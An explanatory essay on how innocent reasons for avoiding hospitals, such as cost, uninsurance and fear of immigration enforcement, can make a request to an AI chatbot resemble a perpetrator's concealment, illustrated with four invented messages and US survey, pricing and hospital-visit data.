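# Innocent reasons for avoiding hospitals and how they resemble concealment by a perpetrator

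## Why can an ordinary request to avoid the hospital look like concealment?

Hospital avoidance means not going to a hospital, delaying going, or not calling an ambulance when an injury or poisoning might need hospital care. People often avoid hospitals, for themselves or for someone with them, because of a barrier such as a bill, an immigration check, a fear of arrest, or the memory of how staff behaved last time. In concealment, someone who caused the injury, or who wants to protect whoever did, keeps the injured person from care so that nobody finds out.

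Both sorts of people can now turn to an assistant, a general-purpose AI chatbot such as ChatGPT that answers members of the public, and ask how to look after someone at home. Their requests can read almost alike. Four invented messages show how close they come:

- The ladder message: "My roommate fell off a ladder and hit his head. He can't afford the ER. How do I take care of him here?"
- The pills message: "My brother took too many pills. We're scared immigration will be at the hospital. What can we do at home?"
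- The push message: "I pushed my partner and she hit her head. She says she doesn't want to go to the hospital. What should I do for her?"
- The drink message: "I put something in a man's drink and now he won't wake up. I can't take him in, the hospital will ask questions. What do I do?"

The sender of the drink message admits to what is very probably a crime, and few readers would hesitate over it. The ladder message looks harmless, mostly because it contains no such admission. Without the admission, the drink message describes a man who had a drink and won't wake, and whose companion is afraid of hospitals, which is roughly what a panicking friend at a party would write. A sender who had shoved the roommate off the ladder could also send the ladder message word for word, though "fell" would then be a lie.

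### How many people ask

Health is an everyday use of assistants. In OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026), dated 23 July, the company put the number of people who bring health questions to ChatGPT at more than 300 million a week. The figure in January was 230 million, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI makes Health in ChatGPT widely available, moving deeper into consumer health*, so it grew by roughly 30% in half a year. There is a daily count too, from January: more than 40 million people worldwide, in OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026), a paper that also put health at over 5% of all ChatGPT messages. (A press release on a study of AI triage, Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026), attaches the 40 million to ChatGPT Health, a dedicated health feature. OpenAI's count was for ChatGPT as a whole.)

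All four senders are writing about somebody else, which is very common, though it might seem a little suspicious. OpenAI estimated that Americans sent ChatGPT more than 40 million messages a week about another person's healthcare between 9 and 29 October 2026, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Academy Launches Free ChatGPT Workshops for Caregivers in Five U.S. Cities* (2026). The match with the daily worldwide number is a coincidence. EconoTimes' *OpenAI brings free ChatGPT workshops to caregivers in five US cities* (2026) points out that the estimate counts messages, not people, and that OpenAI did not explain how it identified those messages. One worried daughter can send thirty messages in an evening. The total also combines questions about a father's blood pressure tablets with questions about a roommate's head wound.

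Still, suppose one in ten thousand of those messages was about an injured person whom somebody hoped to keep out of hospital. That fraction is made up, but it would mean 4,000 messages a week on one product in one country.

### What innocent and guilty senders have in common

Certain features tend to make a request to avoid the hospital look suspicious: urgency, secrecy, fear of questions, vagueness about the cause, and a wish to keep officials out. Each has an innocent explanation as well as a sinister one.

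An urgent request can look the same whether the sender caused the injury or found the person hurt, because either sender wants an answer within minutes. Speed is also the reason people most often give for using chatbots for health. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 US adults in June 2026, in which 28% said they used chatbots to get health information quickly. Late messages are normal too, though they can look furtive. OpenAI's January paper reports that seven in ten US health conversations happen outside clinic hours, which it defines as 8am to 5pm. That share is less striking than OpenAI makes it sound, since fifteen of the day's twenty-four hours fall outside that window.

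In one of the paper's stories, Ayrin Santoso, in San Francisco, asked ChatGPT about her mother in Indonesia, who had suddenly lost vision. The family put it down to fatigue. ChatGPT warned of a hypertensive crisis (dangerously high blood pressure) and a possible stroke. Her mother took a blood pressure reading, which confirmed the fear, and went to hospital. OpenAI chose a case that ended well, so it doesn't show how often such exchanges do. The request was innocent, but it was second-hand and urgent, and the family had been explaining the symptom away. If the symptom had been a head injury instead of vision loss, a stranger might have started to wonder about the family.

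Ordinary people also want to keep health questions private. In the Pew survey, 18% of adults said they used chatbots for health information they were uncomfortable talking about. In a February and March 2026 poll by KFF, a health policy research organisation, 36% of people who used AI for health said they felt more comfortable looking such things up privately, according to Texas 2036's *AI is reshaping how some Americans get health information*. PBS, reporting on a Gallup survey, put the share who were too embarrassed to talk to a person at roughly two in ten.

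The fear of questions sounds like the most damning of the five. Hospital staff ask for a name, an address and insurance details, and they ask what happened, what the patient took and who was there. An uninsured man dreads the question about insurance, a family with an undocumented member dreads the one about the address, and someone who was using illegal drugs with a friend dreads "what did he take?" In some places the law also requires clinicians to report certain injuries to the police or another authority, known as mandatory reporting, so the fear can be well founded. Other people fear how staff will receive their answers. *Americans Turning to AI to Supplement Healthcare Visits*, Raynes and Maese's account of that Gallup survey of more than 5,500 adults in late 2025, reports that 21% of recent AI health users had turned to it because a provider had dismissed or ignored them in the past.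 Any of these people could say "They will ask questions", and so could the sender of the drink message.

Vagueness about the cause can also look like concealment. The sender of the pills message does not name the pills. A guilty sender might leave the name out on purpose, but a frightened sibling may not have found the bottle. The sender may also be worried about privacy. KFF found that 77% of the US public had concerns about the privacy of medical information given to AI tools. Among people who use chatbots for health, 26% were not too comfortable or not at all comfortable sharing personal health information with one, according to Kikuchi and colleagues. A thin account may therefore come from caution, ignorance, or having only one hand free to type.

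The messages differ most in whether the writer wants to keep officials out. That wish drives the pills message and, by implication, the drink message, but it is missing from the ladder message, where the only worry is a bill. A fair number of people turn to assistants because of money. Among recent AI health users, Raynes and Maese report, 14% had used AI because they could not pay for a doctor's visit and 16% because they could not reach a provider. Inability to pay was the reason for 32% of users in households earning under $24,000 a year, compared with 2% in households earning $180,000 or more.

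None of these surveys isolates emergencies, and asking a chatbot about a rash to save the price of a visit is very different from nursing a head injury at home. The surveys do support the narrower claim that people with health questions commonly want a quick, cheap and private answer, so those wants alone are little reason for suspicion. Medical researchers also seem to treat barriers to care as ordinary circumstances. To test how well ChatGPT Health judges urgency, a Mount Sinai team wrote 60 scenarios and ran each under 16 conditions, for 960 exchanges in all. The conditions included a lack of insurance or transport, the patient's race and gender, and the presence of someone playing down the symptoms.

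### What an assistant can check

An assistant asked to help someone avoid the hospital has only the text the sender chose to type and any photograph the sender chose to take. A nurse at a hospital can look at the wound, watch how a couple behave, and send one of them to fetch a form while asking the other what really happened. A person answering an emergency line can at least hear the caller's voice and what is happening in the background.

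Follow-up questions help a good deal in assessing the person's medical condition (is she breathing normally, has she vomited, how many pills did she take and when). They help much less in determining whether the sender harmed her, because every answer comes from the sender. Most guilty senders would answer no to "Did you hurt her?", just as an innocent one would. The assistant cannot question the injured person alone, and it cannot know whether a reply that begins "she says" reports what she actually said.

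More data about the user would do little to change this. Since July 2026, OpenAI has let US users connect their medical records and Apple Health data to ChatGPT, which can use them in its answers. But those records are about the account holder, and in all four messages the injured person is someone else. Even a complete medical history of the injured person would not show who pushed whom.

So the assistant is in effect answering everyone who might send those words, including the roommate with no money and the roommate who did the shoving. How much the wording should raise the estimate of guilt depends on how common each kind of sender is. Before calculating that, it helps to define "guilt", because suspicion tends to combine several things.

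### Who caused it, why avoid the hospital, and whose wish is that?

A reader who grows suspicious of one of these messages usually settles three matters at once: who caused the injury, why anyone is avoiding the hospital, and whose wish it is to stay away. "He hurt her, he's afraid of the police, and he's keeping her at home" arrives in the mind as one story. It contains three claims, and evidence for one of them may be no evidence for the others. If every sender is telling the truth, the answers are these:

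| Message | Who caused the injury? | Why avoid the hospital? | Whose wish is it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ladder | Nobody; he fell | Cost | Unclear; perhaps the roommate's |
| Pills | The brother, by accident or on purpose | Fear of immigration officers | The family's; his own view is missing |
| Push | The sender | No reason given | The partner's, as the sender tells it |
| Drink | The sender | Fear of questions | The sender's; the man is unconscious |

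Only the drink message has all the answers we would expect if the sender were concealing something. The push message is harder to interpret than it first appears, because the sender gives no reason for staying home. Most readers will assume the reason is fear of arrest, and may not notice that they are assuming it.

Suppose that neither partner in the push message has health insurance. The sender did cause the injury, and both partners are also worried about a real bill. Proving either the push or the money trouble would not disprove the other, and the sender may want to avoid the hospital for both reasons. A real barrier is a convenient excuse for someone with something to hide, because they don't have to invent it.

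Causing an injury is not always a crime. The roommate may have fallen because the sender, who was supposed to be holding the ladder, was looking at a phone. The sender caused the fall, probably feels dreadful, and may be evasive about how it happened, but has not committed an offence that anyone would want to conceal from a hospital. Someone who finds a friend unconscious after taking drugs may also be terrified of the police despite having had no part in it.

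People most often forget to ask whose wish it is to avoid the hospital. An adult who understands the risk can generally refuse medical care, and the partner in the push message might have her own reasons to. She might dread the bill, think the bump is nothing, or have had a bad time in that emergency room before. She might want to spare the sender an arrest, perhaps because the sender pays the rent. That last case is close to concealment because she is helping to hide who hurt her, but nobody is keeping her from care unless she is refusing it out of fear of the sender. It is also possible that she never said she wanted to avoid the hospital.

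In the pills message, the wish to avoid the hospital is the family's, and its members may not all want the same thing. A parent could be at risk from immigration officers while the brother on the floor is a citizen with nothing to fear from them. The family would then be weighing the parent's danger against the brother's. That agonising choice could end as badly for the brother as malice would, but nobody would be hiding a crime against him.

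How an assistant should word its replies is a separate problem, but a man who will not wake needs an ambulance whatever the answers are. A family facing an overdose needs urgent expert help whether or not its papers are in order. The partner's refusal is harder to judge. A blow to the head can leave a person confused, so even if she did refuse, she may not have been in a state to decide.

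## How do cost and lack of insurance keep people from emergency care?

The sender of the ladder message gives one reason for keeping the roommate at home: the roommate can't afford the emergency room. If that is true and he has no insurance, his bill would depend on the city, the hospital and the tests he needs. Nobody is likely to tell him the total before he goes, but published prices allow a fair guess.

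### How a visit becomes a bill

A single emergency visit in the United States can produce several bills. The ambulance operator charges for the ride. The hospital charges a facility fee for using its emergency department, and this fee rises with the complexity of the case. Scans and blood tests are charged separately. The emergency doctor and the radiologist who reads the scan may each send a separate bill. Facility fees make up about 80% of the cost of an emergency visit, according to *Payer Type and Emergency Department Visit Prices* (Morey, Winters and colleagues, 2024).

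Suppose the roommate lives in Los Angeles County, five miles from a hospital. *General Public Ambulance Rates* (Tadeo, 2026) lists the most that ambulance operators there may charge. *Comparison of US Hospital Cash Prices and Commercial Negotiated Prices* (Jiang, Makary and Bai, 2021) collects the cash prices for the scan and blood tests that hospitals offer people who pay without insurance.

| Charge | Price | Basis |
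| --- | --- | --- |
| Basic ambulance, emergency call | $2,385 | County maximum from July 2026 (Tadeo) |
| Five miles at $31 a mile | $155 | County maximum from July 2026 (Tadeo) |
| Facility fee, moderately complex case | $699 | Median cash price, late 2022 (Morey and colleagues) |
| CT scan of the head | $1,037 | Median cash price, 2021 (Jiang and colleagues) |
| Blood count, basic chemistry, clotting time | $170 | Median cash prices, 2021 (Jiang and colleagues) |
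| Doctors | about $175 | Estimate: the 20% left over if the facility fee is 80% |
| Total | about $4,620 | |

The estimate for doctors is the least certain. The hospital prices are four or five years old and vary widely. A quarter of hospitals charged under $595 for the scan, and a quarter charged over $1,525. *The relationship between community social risk factors*, a study of hospital prices in 2022, puts cash prices at about 55% of list prices, so a hospital that billed its full list prices would charge roughly $3,500 for the facility fee, scan and blood tests instead of $1,906. These estimates are for a clear scan. If it shows bleeding, the roommate will need a hospital bed and perhaps an operation.

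The ambulance ride accounts for more than half of the total. Rides are expensive in Los Angeles and not much cheaper in New York, where the New York City Fire Department's *Notice of Adoption of Amendments to Fire Department Rule 3 RCNY 8400-02* (2026) raised the charge for a basic ambulance from $1,385 to $1,793 in July.

Even without the ambulance, the visit would cost about $2,080. According to the Federal Reserve's *Economic Well-Being of U.S. Households in 2025* (2026), only half of US adults could cover an expense of $2,000 or more from savings, and 12% could not pay an unexpected $400 by any means.

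Insurance would help the roommate less than he might expect. Most plans have a deductible, an amount the patient pays each year before the insurer starts paying for most care. *Older Adults' Perspectives on Emergency Department Costs During COVID-19* (Solnick and colleagues, 2023) gives the average deductible for one person as $1,669 in 2021. Until he has met his own deductible, he pays the price his insurer negotiated. For the facility fee in the table, the median negotiated price was $838, more than the cash price.

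### What the law guarantees

The Emergency Medical Treatment and Labor Act, a 1986 federal law, requires emergency departments to screen anyone who arrives asking for care and to stabilise any emergency they find. *Why Do Patients Opt for the Emergency Department over Other Care Choices?* notes that they must do this regardless of the patient's ability to pay.

The law does not cancel the bill or limit its size, and the hospital's duty to treat ends once the patient is stable. If the roommate has a concussion and needs to see a neurologist in two weeks, the neurologist can ask for payment up front. So a person may be unable to afford care even though the hospital has to treat the emergency.

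People who already owe a hospital money may doubt that it will treat them. In a survey by the Leukemia & Lymphoma Society (LLS, 2023), 21% of people with past or present medical debt had avoided going back to a provider they owed because they feared it would not treat them. A clinic or specialist might refuse, but an emergency department is not allowed to refuse emergency care because of a debt. Someone frightened by an unpaid bill could easily miss that distinction.

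Charity care, which is free or discounted treatment for patients who cannot pay, is the main way to reduce a hospital bill. Federal tax law requires nonprofit hospitals to have a written policy on it, but each hospital decides who qualifies. Patients can apply after treatment, so the roommate could have his head scanned tonight and apply next week. He would have to know that he could apply, though, and nearly half of the people in the LLS survey were unaware that many providers offer financial help. Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes, also pays for some emergencies, including those of some immigrants, who may have other reasons to fear applying.

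The No Surprises Act would do little for him because he is uninsured. It protects insured patients from surprise bills, in which a provider outside the insurer's network charges the patient whatever the insurer did not pay. The Act bans these bills for emergency care, out-of-network treatment at in-network facilities and air ambulances, according to AMCP's *Summary of the No Surprises Act Enforcement Act* (2026). It does not change deductibles, as Solnick and colleagues point out.

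The list leaves out ground ambulances, even though patients hardly ever choose their ambulance company. Congress excluded them partly because ambulance services differ so much. Rural ambulances, for example, travel farther and have fewer trips over which to spread their costs. The Petrie-Flom Center (2025), a health law centre at Harvard, describes how hard legislators found it to write one rule for all services. More than one in four ambulance trips by privately insured people may result in a surprise bill, according to Harden-Stein and Hoadley's *Consumers Still Face Surprise Bills for Ground Ambulances*. A federal advisory committee recommended reforms in 2024, but Congress has not acted on them. By June 2026, 24 states had passed their own laws covering emergency ground ambulances, according to *Emergency Ground Ambulance Costs*, a report from the insurer Elevance Health's Public Policy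 Institute.

In some other countries, people fear that a hospital will detain them if they can't pay. In 2015 the High Court of Kenya ruled that Pumwani Maternity Hospital in Nairobi had violated the rights of two women by detaining them over unpaid bills. In Nairobi, "if we take her they won't let her leave" could have been a sensible worry about money, though it sounds like an invention or a threat to a reader who knows only American hospitals. Public insurance doesn't entirely remove the problem of cost. In *Counting the Cost*, a study of emergency patients in Newfoundland and Labrador, Canadians complained of high ambulance charges and expensive medicines.

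### How many people go without care

In several national surveys, the share of American adults who go without care because of cost ranges from about one in eight to half. KFF's *Americans' Challenges with Health Care Costs* (2026) puts it at 28%. Two other reports use federal surveys. KFF's *How Does Cost Affect Access to Health Care?* (2026) uses the National Health Interview Survey, and Hartman and Walsh's *Unaffordable Health Care Costs* (2026) uses the Behavioral Risk Factor Surveillance System. West Health's *Americans' Ability to Afford Healthcare Falls to Five-Year Low* (2026) presents Gallup's affordability index.

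| Survey | When, and how many adults | What it counted | All adults | Uninsured |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| KFF | May 2026; 25,873 | Skipped or postponed needed care because of cost in the past 12 months | 28% | 62% (under 65) |
| Federal Reserve | October 2025; nearly 13,000 | Went without at least one of five kinds of care, including dental care | 26% | 45% |
| National Health Interview Survey (KFF) | 2024 | Delayed or went without medical or mental health care, or rationed drugs | 17% | |
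| Behavioral Risk Factor Surveillance System (Hartman and Walsh) | 2024 | Needed to see a doctor but could not afford it | 12.4% | 43.3% |
| West Health and Gallup | October to December 2025; 5,660 | Could not consistently get and pay for care and medicines | 51% | |

Much of the spread comes from how surveys word the question. KFF asked people whether they had ["skipped or postponed getting health care you needed because of the cost"], so its figure includes people who saw a doctor three months late.

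The question in Hartman and Walsh's survey was whether people had needed a doctor but been unable to go, so it may not count those who went late. The Federal Reserve's survey, which ran from 17 to 28 October according to American Banker's *Fed survey*, is broader because it includes dental care. Dental care was the kind people most often went without (18%), while 15% had gone without seeing a doctor or specialist, which is close to Hartman and Walsh's 12.4%.

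Definitions may also explain a strange fall in the National Health Interview Survey figure. KFF's *How Does Cost Affect Access to Care?* gave 28% for 2023, eleven points above the figure for 2024. The Federal Reserve's figure rose by a point over the same year, so a sudden improvement is unlikely, and KFF probably counted fewer kinds of care the second time. The 51% from West Health and Gallup includes people who lack access to care as well as those who were recently unable to pay, so it is not the share who skipped treatment.

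Uninsured people are far more likely to go without care, but most people who go without it are insured. According to Federal Reserve figures, 91% of adults had insurance, and 24% of them went without some care, compared with 45% of uninsured adults. Among those who went without, there were therefore about five insured people for every uninsured one. Learning that the roommate has insurance would therefore be poor evidence that the money worry is a lie.

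At the end of 2025 Congress let extra subsidies lapse for plans bought through the Affordable Care Act marketplaces, and premiums jumped. Enrolment in January was more than a million lower than in 2025, and KFF estimated that it would fall by nearly 5 million over the year, according to CBS News' *Less than half of Americans can afford quality healthcare, Gallup finds*. States Newsroom's *Nearly half of adults struggled to afford healthcare last year, survey finds* (2026) reports that many of those who stayed moved to cheaper plans and that the average marketplace deductible rose by about $1,000.

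Some people who leave a marketplace plan find cover through a job, so not all of them become uninsured. Before the change, 27.5 million Americans had no insurance, according to USAFacts' *How many people skip medical treatment due to healthcare costs?*. In KFF's May 2026 survey, 8% of adults said they had none, which doesn't look like a surge. But nearly all respondents answered online and in English, and such a survey could easily miss people who had just lost their cover.

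### Emergencies and ambulances

These surveys all cover care in general, so they don't show how many people avoid emergency care in particular. Someone who put off a dental crown and someone who stayed home with chest pain can give the same answer.

In June 2020, Solnick and colleagues asked 2,074 Americans aged 50 to 80 whether, in the past two years, they had thought they needed the emergency department but stayed away because of the cost. Seven per cent said yes. Among people who had either used an emergency department or avoided one over cost, the figure was 22%. That group leaves out anyone who stayed away for another reason, so the 22% is not a share of all emergencies. Within the group, uninsured people had about five times the odds of avoiding care over cost, after adjustment for income, age and health.

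The survey took place early in the pandemic and before the No Surprises Act, and it left out everyone under 50. Younger adults might well avoid emergency care more often, since respondents aged 50 to 54 had much higher odds of doing so than the oldest respondents. Respondents also judged for themselves whether they needed emergency care, and some were probably wrong.

In a May 2024 YouGov poll of 1,141 adult citizens, 23% said they had at some time deliberately not called an ambulance because of the cost, in an emergency that needed immediate transport. The last time this happened, 91% of them got to a hospital anyway. Friends or relatives drove about half, 18% drove themselves, and 13% took a ride from a service such as Uber. Given how much of the roommate's bill was for the ambulance, skipping the ambulance is an understandable way to save money, but a friend who is driving can do little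 if the passenger stops breathing.

The remaining 9% are about 2% of all adults. The sample is so small that this figure is very rough, but it would still mean that several million people never reached a hospital the last time they decided against an ambulance. The situation in the ladder message is therefore much less common than the headline surveys suggest, but an assistant with hundreds of millions of users should still expect to hear about it often.

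Cost seems to matter most when the danger is not obvious. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Emergency Department Use Across Income Groups Following an Increase in Cost-Sharing*, studied the records of 5.4 million patients in Hong Kong, where public hospitals had raised their emergency fee from about US$13 to US$23 a visit. Visits for urgent and nonurgent conditions fell in every income group, but visits for the most serious emergencies did not change significantly. A ten-dollar rise in Hong Kong can't show how many Americans a bill of $4,620 would deter, but the pattern is worrying for head injuries, because a person can be bleeding inside the skull and still feel fine. A man found unconscious at the foot of a ladder will probably get an ambulance whatever it costs, but if he gets up, says he is fine and asks the price of a scan, he may stay at home.

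## How does fear of immigration enforcement keep people from hospitals?

The family in the pills message is afraid that immigration officers will be at the hospital. In 2024, federal policy kept officers away from hospitals in all but unusual cases. That policy ended in January 2025, and since then the government has also begun using health insurance records to find people it wants to deport.

### Officers in hospitals

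Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) is the federal agency that arrests and deports people living in the United States without permission. In 2011 its director issued a memo against arrests, interviews, searches and surveillance at "sensitive locations", which included hospitals, schools and places of worship. A 2021 version widened the protection, but the Trump administration rescinded it on 20 January 2025 (Blackburn and Callaghan, 2025, *U.S. Public Opinion About Immigration Enforcement in Sensitive Locations*). The replacement sets no specific limits and lets officers decide whether to act at these locations, according to News21's *Advocates fight for immigrant health care amid cuts to coverage, increased enforcement*. KFF (2026) still described the protection as withdrawn in April 2026.

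The Constitution still limits what officers can do inside a hospital. Pillai (2026) explains in *Health Care Providers Warn of Impacts of Increased ICE Presence* that they can enter a lobby or waiting room without a warrant, but need one from a judge to enter places where people reasonably expect privacy, such as examination rooms. Health workers have nevertheless reported officers in examination rooms without one. Some states also have their own rules. According to *California nurses decry Ice presence at hospitals*, California requires county-run hospitals to limit what they tell immigration authorities and to record officers' visits, but only encourages other hospitals to do so. The brother's protection could therefore depend on which hospital the ambulance crew took him to.

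Nobody seems to have published a national count of arrests in hospitals, so it is hard to say how common they are. The Texas Tribune reports that officers have staked out hospitals elsewhere in the country, but that there were no confirmed sightings near hospitals in Texas. Some of the officers patients see are guarding detainees who need treatment. Barajas (2026) describes a growing number of people arriving at hospitals already in custody. According to The LA Local, Los Angeles County's public hospitals have had a policy since March 2026 on how staff should deal with the officers who accompany these patients. A family in the waiting room can't easily tell a guard from an officer looking for someone to arrest. Probably many more people fear being arrested when they seek treatment than are arrested, but that is a guess from scattered reports.

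Patients also risk being detained on the way to a hospital, which the hospital's own policy cannot prevent. In 2025, the Tribune reports, agents at a checkpoint in Sarita, Texas, detained an 11-year-old girl with a brain tumour and her family on their way to Houston for surgery. The government later deported the family.

### Questions and records

Since November 2024, Governor Greg Abbott has required Texas hospitals to ask patients about their citizenship status and report the answers to the state's health agency. The Tribune described the order as still in effect in 2026. Patients can decline to answer, and the hospital must treat their emergency either way, but someone frightened and in pain may not realise that the question is optional.

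Medicaid data are a more direct threat. Undocumented immigrants cannot get ordinary Medicaid, but Emergency Medicaid pays for their emergency care if they meet its other conditions, such as low income. To apply, they have to give a government programme their name and address. In June 2025 federal health officials passed personal data on noncitizens in Medicaid to the Department of Homeland Security, which includes ICE, and a group of states sued.

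The Medicaid data ICE can now receive depends on the state and on the person's immigration status. In December 2025 the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, in its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2025), set limits for the 22 states in the case, which include California, New York and Illinois but not Texas or Florida. From those states' Medicaid data, ICE can receive a person's citizenship and immigration status, address, phone number, date of birth and Medicaid number, and only if the person is in the country unlawfully. It cannot receive health records or any information about citizens and permanent residents. On 3 September 2026 the same judge, Vince Chhabria, confirmed that people with valid visas are also protected, according to Becker's *California judge limits ICE access to Medicaid data*. He told the two sides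 to negotiate over people with temporary permission to stay, including those who came as children and have DACA status.

The government has not kept to those limits. After the states complained, it agreed on 30 April to stop using their data for immigration enforcement until the judge clarified his order, according to *Gov't Pauses Medicaid Data Use For ICE Amid Injunction Fight* (Adlin, 2026). *ICE shared Medicaid data it wasn't supposed to have with Palantir* (Joffe-Block, 2026) reports that court filings in July revealed that Medicaid officials had improperly shared data about millions of people with ICE, which had passed the data to Palantir, a data analysis company. Families would therefore have some reason to doubt assurances that the court protects their medical records.

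Staying home reduces this risk less than it might seem to. If the brother is already enrolled in Medicaid, the programme has his address whether or not he goes to hospital tonight. If he isn't enrolled, he can accept treatment without applying, though he will owe the bill.

Some patients in Los Angeles appear to have avoided Emergency Medicaid in 2018, when the government announced a plan to count the use of more public benefits against people applying for permanent residence (the "public charge" rule). *Self-Pay Emergency Department Visits by Undocumented Patients After 2018 Public Charge Announcement* estimates that about 1,755 visits by likely undocumented patients shifted to self-payment, although Emergency Medicaid might have covered them in full. The hospitals' list charge was about $5,670 for an uncomplicated visit. The average number of visits per patient did not change, so these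 patients still came despite the risk of a large bill. Others in their position might stay home and truthfully tell a friend that they can't afford to go. The worry about the bill in the ladder message could likewise stem from a fear of immigration officers.

### Germany and England

Fear of enforcement can also keep people from hospitals in Germany, where Section 87 of the Residence Act requires most public authorities to tell the immigration authorities about anyone they learn is in the country without permission. Undocumented people have a right to treatment for acute illness and pain, but for a planned appointment they normally need a certificate from the local welfare office, which has to report them. In an emergency, the hospital treats the patient first and claims the money from the welfare office afterwards. Medical confidentiality then extends to what the hospital tells the office,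 so the office should not pass it on, but frightened families would need to know a good deal of administrative law to be reassured by this.

In England, emergency departments treat everyone free of charge, whatever their immigration status. Charges can start once the hospital admits the patient, and an undocumented patient may owe 150% of the standard National Health Service price. Hospitals can report debts of £500 or more, unpaid for two months, to the Home Office, the department in charge of immigration, which can refuse a later immigration application over such a debt. An arrangement that gave the Home Office patients' addresses from health service records largely ended in 2018 after doctors and members of parliament objected. Someone in London who wants to handle an overdose at home "because of the Home Office" may be thinking of the old arrangement, or of the debt a night on a ward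 could create.

### How many immigrants stay away

KFF (2025) and *The New York Times* surveyed 1,805 immigrant adults in the United States between August and October 2025. Fourteen percent said that they or a family member had avoided medical care since January because of concerns about drawing attention to someone's immigration status. Among likely undocumented respondents, 48% said this. KFF counted respondents as likely undocumented if they were not citizens and had neither a green card nor a valid work or student visa.

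The 48% figure comes from only 151 people, so its margin of error is plus or minus 10 points. It also counts anyone with a relative who stayed away. In KFF's full results, 7% of all immigrants said they had avoided care themselves, and 9% said a family member had. Even 7% would be a few million adults.

Legal status does not remove the fear. Pillai reports that 14% of immigrants with a green card or visa, and 8% of naturalised citizens, said that they or a relative had avoided care. Many of those citizens were presumably worried about a relative, so the brother's citizenship would be little reason to doubt his family's story.

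About half of the immigrants (51%) were somewhat or very concerned that health workers would share patients' immigration status with the authorities. Among those who were likely undocumented, the share was 78%.

Cost keeps more immigrants from care than immigration enforcement does. In the same survey, 29% had skipped or postponed care in the past year. Of those, 63% gave cost or lack of insurance as a reason and 19% gave immigration status. They could choose both, and both probably applied to many of them, since 46% of likely undocumented adults had no insurance. Like the surveys about cost, this one covered medical care in general rather than emergencies specifically.

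### What hospital records show

Hospital records avoid some of these problems because they count visits to emergency departments. The most detailed study comes from Los Angeles, where ICE greatly expanded its operations in early June 2025. Sarah Axeen and colleagues at the University of Southern California published it in *JAMA Network Open* on 5 October 2026, and Millman (2026) summarises it in *As Immigration Enforcement Increased in L.A., Foreign-Born Patients Made Fewer ER Visits*.

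The researchers used records from three safety-net hospitals, which treat many patients with little or no insurance. The records covered the 12 months before June 2025 and the four months after, and included patients' self-reported country of birth. The researchers compared the change in visits by foreign-born patients with the change among US-born patients at the same hospitals, which helps rule out causes that would affect both groups, such as a quiet summer.

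In the first four weeks, emergency visits by foreign-born patients fell by more than 20% relative to visits by US-born patients. By October the gap had narrowed to 10%. But the foreign-born patients who did come were more likely to need admission. Compared with US-born patients, the share admitted rose by 4.8 percentage points among patients born in Mexico, 5.1 among those born in Central or South America, and 2.5 among those born in Asia.

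An earlier analysis by many of the same researchers makes a coincidence less likely. Cordova, Axeen and colleagues (2026), in an abstract in *Western Regional SAEM Abstracts Issue 2026*, examined 196,305 emergency visits and hospital stays from January to October 2025. They found that trends in visits by US-born, Mexican-born and Central American-born patients had not been diverging before the raids. Afterwards, relative to US-born patients, Mexican-born patients made 138 fewer visits a week and Central American-born patients made 127 fewer.

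The higher admission rate could mean that people delayed care and got worse. Someone who waits four days with appendicitis may arrive with a burst appendix. But the rate would also rise if people with minor complaints stopped coming. Suppose an emergency department used to see 100 foreign-born patients a day and admitted 20 of them. If 20 people with minor complaints stay home, it still admits 20, now out of 80, and the admission rate rises from 20% to 25% though no one is sicker. With 15 people missing, which is closer to the average fall over the four months, the rate would reach 23.5%. In this example, missing minor cases would account for most of the increase among Mexican-born patients, and delay might account for the rest.

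Fear of immigration enforcement sometimes keeps people at home even when they are in danger. A paediatrician told KFF Health News about a 14-year-old boy who was close to a diabetic coma because his parents had been too frightened to go out and refill his insulin. Stories like this can't show how often it happens.

Salhi, Rapaport and colleagues (2026), in *Trends in Emergency Department Visits Among Undocumented Patients*, compared visits to five Massachusetts hospitals in the 24 weeks before and after the hospital policy ended. Hospitals there don't record immigration status, so the researchers looked at patients who had a limited form of state insurance open to undocumented people, or no insurance on record. Visits by adults in this group fell by 11.2%, while total visits to the hospitals hardly changed. The group's visits in the most urgent category, including those by children, went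 from 104 to 122. These numbers are too small to establish a rise, but they don't suggest that people with the most obvious emergencies stayed away. The fee increase in Hong Kong produced a similar pattern. Salhi and colleagues point out that some patients may have left the area. Departures could explain part of the fall in other places too.

The change was smaller in San Francisco, where emergency visits by likely undocumented patients at one safety-net hospital fell by 6% relative to a comparison group between the first half of 2024 and the first half of 2025, according to *Impact of Federal Anti-Immigrant Rhetoric and Policies on Emergency Department Visits* (2026). For routine care, *Changes in Outpatient and Telehealth Visits Among Undocumented Patients* reports no meaningful change in total visits in a public health system, although likely undocumented patients made more of their visits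 by phone or video. Remote visits are a sensible way to avoid a waiting room, but a patient who needs a head scan still has to go in person.

Texas reported the steepest fall, and its figures are the hardest to interpret. In November 2024, the first month of the citizenship question, hospitals recorded about 30,000 visits by undocumented patients. By August 2025 the number was 20,345, a drop of 32%, while visits by patients in the country legally rose by 14%. The Tribune points out that the count includes only patients who chose to say they were undocumented. If more of them declined to answer as enforcement increased, the number would fall even if just as many people came. (Los Angeles is not entirely safe from this objection either, since a nervous patient could claim to have been born in San Diego.)

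The average cost of an undocumented patient's visit rose from $3,409 in November to $5,100 in August. Multiplied by the number of visits, that makes about $102 million in November and $104 million in August, so the total cost hardly changed even though the count fell by nearly 10,000 visits. The missing visits were probably inexpensive ones, but the cost figures don't show why they are missing. Either people with minor problems stayed home, or they came and didn't disclose their status, while people with serious problems had to disclose theirs because they needed Emergency Medicaid to pay for a long stay.

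### When the injured person begs not to go

South Texas Health System in Edinburg had one of the steepest drops in Texas, from 1,127 visits to 538. In October 2025, a 54-year-old undocumented woman in Edinburg missed her chair at a child's birthday party and fell on a tile floor. Her head was throbbing and pain ran down her back, but she begged, "Don't take me to the hospital." She told the Tribune that immigration officers had already detained two of her distant relatives and deported another, and that she was afraid of being separated from her children, who are all US citizens.

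She had trouble with her vision for a couple of weeks, and months later she still had headaches, dizzy spells and some memory loss. In January she finally went to a clinic she trusted. If another guest at the party had asked an assistant for help, the message would have been very close to the push message. In both, the sender says that a woman has hit her head and doesn't want to go to hospital. But this woman really didn't want to go, and nobody had pushed her.

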